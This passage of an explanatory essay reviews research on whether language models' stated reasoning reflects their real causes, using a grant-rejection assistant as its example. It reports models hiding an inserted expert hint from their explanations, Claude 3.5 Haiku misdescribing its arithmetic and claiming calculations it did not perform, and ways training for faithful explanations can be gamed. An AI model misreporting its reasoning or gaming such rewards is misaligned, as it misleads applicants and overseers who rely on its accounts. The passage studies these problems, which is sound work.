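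Reasons given before the choice mentioned distance more often than reasons given after it, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Writing about distance may have given it more weight in the choice, but Cai and colleagues did not test this.

The foundation's assistant avoids this problem by deciding before it reasons. If it reasoned first, the reason could influence the decision, but some applicants might get a different result. If an auditor asks for reasoning from a system that normally decides without any, the auditor may be examining decisions the system would not otherwise have made.

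### Copying part of one run into another

Tests that look inside the model leave the text unchanged. In *activation patching*, a tester runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, then copies the numbers that make up its internal state at certain words from the first run into the same place in the second. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, that place probably carried the relevant information.

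Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used patching to check whether tests that edit a trace give accurate results. Their models followed chains of facts about made-up names and wrote down the name they reached at each step. For each step, the researchers prepared a second run with one fact changed, so that the step produced a different name and the chain ended in a different answer, which they could work out in advance. They then copied the model's internal values for that name from the second run into the original.

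When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used patching on the model Qwen3-4B, it gave the predicted answer in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when they copied the numbers into an unrelated place. When they replaced the name in the written trace instead, it gave that answer in 88.2 per cent. They conclude that text edits overstate how much stated steps matter, perhaps because the model can reread the altered words. But part of the gap may arise because patching seems to miss some real influences. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83 per cent of the time.

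The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its stated steps as the chains grew longer, with the rate falling from 68.4 per cent for two steps to 29.7 per cent for six. Jia and Mu found the opposite, with planted errors doing more damage on harder tasks. Longer chains of invented facts and harder exam questions may be difficult in different ways, so neither result supports a general rule about how difficulty affects a model's reliance on its stated steps.

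### Evidence that a cause reached the explanation

*What Would Falsify It?* asks what would prove that a post-hoc explanation, such as one of the foundation's letters, drew on the real cause. Its experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. The three main models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations credited the expert in 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases.

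The paper proposes that researchers who report a sign of the cause inside a model should also repeat the procedure with the identity of that cause removed. In one patching test, the researcher copied numbers from the run in which a model gave its answer into the run in which it explained the answer, and measured how far the likely next words shifted. The shift was 0.194 when the copied numbers came from a run with the original expert opinion, and 0.189 when they came from a run in which the expert had picked a different option. Patching clearly disturbed the explanation, but which option the expert had named made almost no difference. Without the second measurement, the researcher could have mistaken the disturbance for evidence that the explanation used the expert's opinion.

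In another test, the researcher looked for a direction in the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B that tracked which option the expert had named. The researcher found one and could recover the option from it very accurately. Erasing it shifted the explanation about 0.28 per cent as much as changing the expert's opinion did, and more than erasing a random direction did. But when the researcher scrambled the labels for the expert's choice and repeated the search, the resulting direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, whereas the paper's standard required less than half.

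Neither of the other two main models met the standard. In one, erasing or replacing the direction had no measurable effect, and in the other any effect was negligible. A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met the standard on one measure. However, the intervention changed the model's internal state about three times as much as the scrambled comparison did and twelve times as much as the random one, which could explain why its effect was larger.

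The paper's verdict is "not established", which is a weaker claim than that the explanations ignored the expert. The models could still read the expert's opinion while explaining, so it could have influenced the explanation without passing through the place the researcher edited. The experiment doesn't settle whether these models used the cause without naming it, and it shows how easily a researcher could wrongly conclude that they had.

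Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model whose account of its reasoning did not match what researchers found inside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to find its own way of doing it.

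Changing the numbers in the question would probably not have exposed this, because both methods give the same answer when they work. The description would also be useful to a child learning to add, but that isn't evidence that it accurately reports how the answer was produced.

In the same research, the model's stated reasoning matched its internal computation more closely when it had to work out the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step represented inside it. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. These are individual examples, and the method captures only a fraction of a model's computation. Analysing a prompt of a few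 dozen words also took several hours of human work, so the method is impractical for checking every refusal letter.

### Rewarding explanations that disclose a cause

Developers could also train models to give more faithful explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It inserted either random words or a sentence such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

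In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model says Jordan wants to take the credit. Because the answer changed, the paper's faithfulness rule rewards an explanation of the new answer if it mentions "secretly". If the answer had not changed, the explanation would have to leave the word out to earn the reward. The model writes 16 explanations for each case, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that earned the reward.

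The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation started near zero for most of the tests. After training, it reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen when the insertions were random words, and 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen when they were other people's opinions. Half of the insertions changed the answer, so if explanations wrongly mentioned an insertion as often as they wrongly omitted one, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that they correctly indicated whether the insertion had changed the answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

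The paper reports the same two figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for a separate experiment in which the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an opinion had changed their decision. This may be a reporting error, so the figures call for caution. In that experiment, the trained models could detect what had influenced them but still failed to mention influential insertions when they explained themselves.

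The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, with correlations of up to 0.691, but barely to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.178 on opinions, which corresponds to being right about 59 per cent of the time. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. If the foundation trained its assistant to disclose the influence of covering notes, it would have little reason to expect the assistant to disclose the influence of a university's name.

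### Passing the test without explaining better

The researchers guarded against some easy ways of earning the reward. Because half of the insertions were influential, a model that always or never mentioned them would get a correlation of zero. The trained models did not copy more of the question into their explanations, but they wrote shorter ones, especially when they mentioned no insertion. Shorter explanations reduce the risk of a wrong mention but give the reader less information.

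Other shortcuts remain possible. The program that detects mentions looks for the inserted word or a variant of it, so "the word 'secretly' did not affect my answer" would count as disclosing its influence. The rest of the explanation could also be false without affecting the reward. The training data recorded which insertions had influenced the original model, but the model's decisions may have changed during training, and the paper does not measure how much.

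A model could also learn which insertions usually matter without learning anything about itself. Anyone can guess that "secretly" affects a judgement about Jordan's motives. To test for this, the researchers could train a second model to explain the original model's decisions for the same reward. If the second model did equally well, the original's score would reflect general knowledge about influential words. Karvonen and colleagues found that two small models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own, so this is a real possibility.

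The same kind of reward could train the assistant to acknowledge a note only when the note had an effect. The foundation could remove covering notes from past applications and reward the assistant for writing "your note affected our decision" only where the removal made a difference. It would have to compare scores instead of verdicts, because a reward based on changed verdicts would teach the assistant to omit the acknowledgement when a note raised a score but left it below the cutoff.

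### How much credit a rationale deserves

Wang separates three things researchers often treat as one: predicting a decision, producing a rationale for it and explaining it. He argues that the evidence supports crediting language models with predictions and rationales, but not yet with explanations. His standard for explaining human decisions also suits an assistant's account of its own decisions. Under this standard, anyone who claims that a model has explained a decision should specify the cause, show that a system that merely invents good reasons would not do as well, use evidence suited to that cause, and claim no more than the tested cases support.

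People might not meet this standard either. Wang cites an experiment in which researchers secretly switched the results of people's choices, and the participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. He thinks this supports his caution, because psychologists treat people's accounts of their own decisions as data that need checking. Others argue that an explanation is adequate if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts that as a separate purpose, but an explanation that gives a false cause can fail to serve it. If the grant applicant spends her appeal arguing about equipment when her university was the real reason for the rejection, the letter has made the decision harder to contest.

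Zaman and Srivastava make the best case for giving models partial credit when their stated reasoning leaves something out. A short text cannot record everything in a computation spread across billions of numbers, so an omission may result from compression. They tested this by having models answer the same questions containing hints many times. When the hint came from a supposed Stanford professor, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in about 90 per cent of cases.

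That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89 per cent of the time. A user normally sees one explanation and cannot tell which of the 16 it is. Repeated attempts also made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, compression is a poor explanation for those omissions.

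They are right, however, that a stated cause can be true even when other causes are left out. If lowering the equipment share makes the assistant more likely to accept the river survey, the foundation can truthfully tell the applicant that the equipment limit contributed to her rejection. It should not imply that the limit was the only obstacle unless it has also tested the factors that the letter leaves out.
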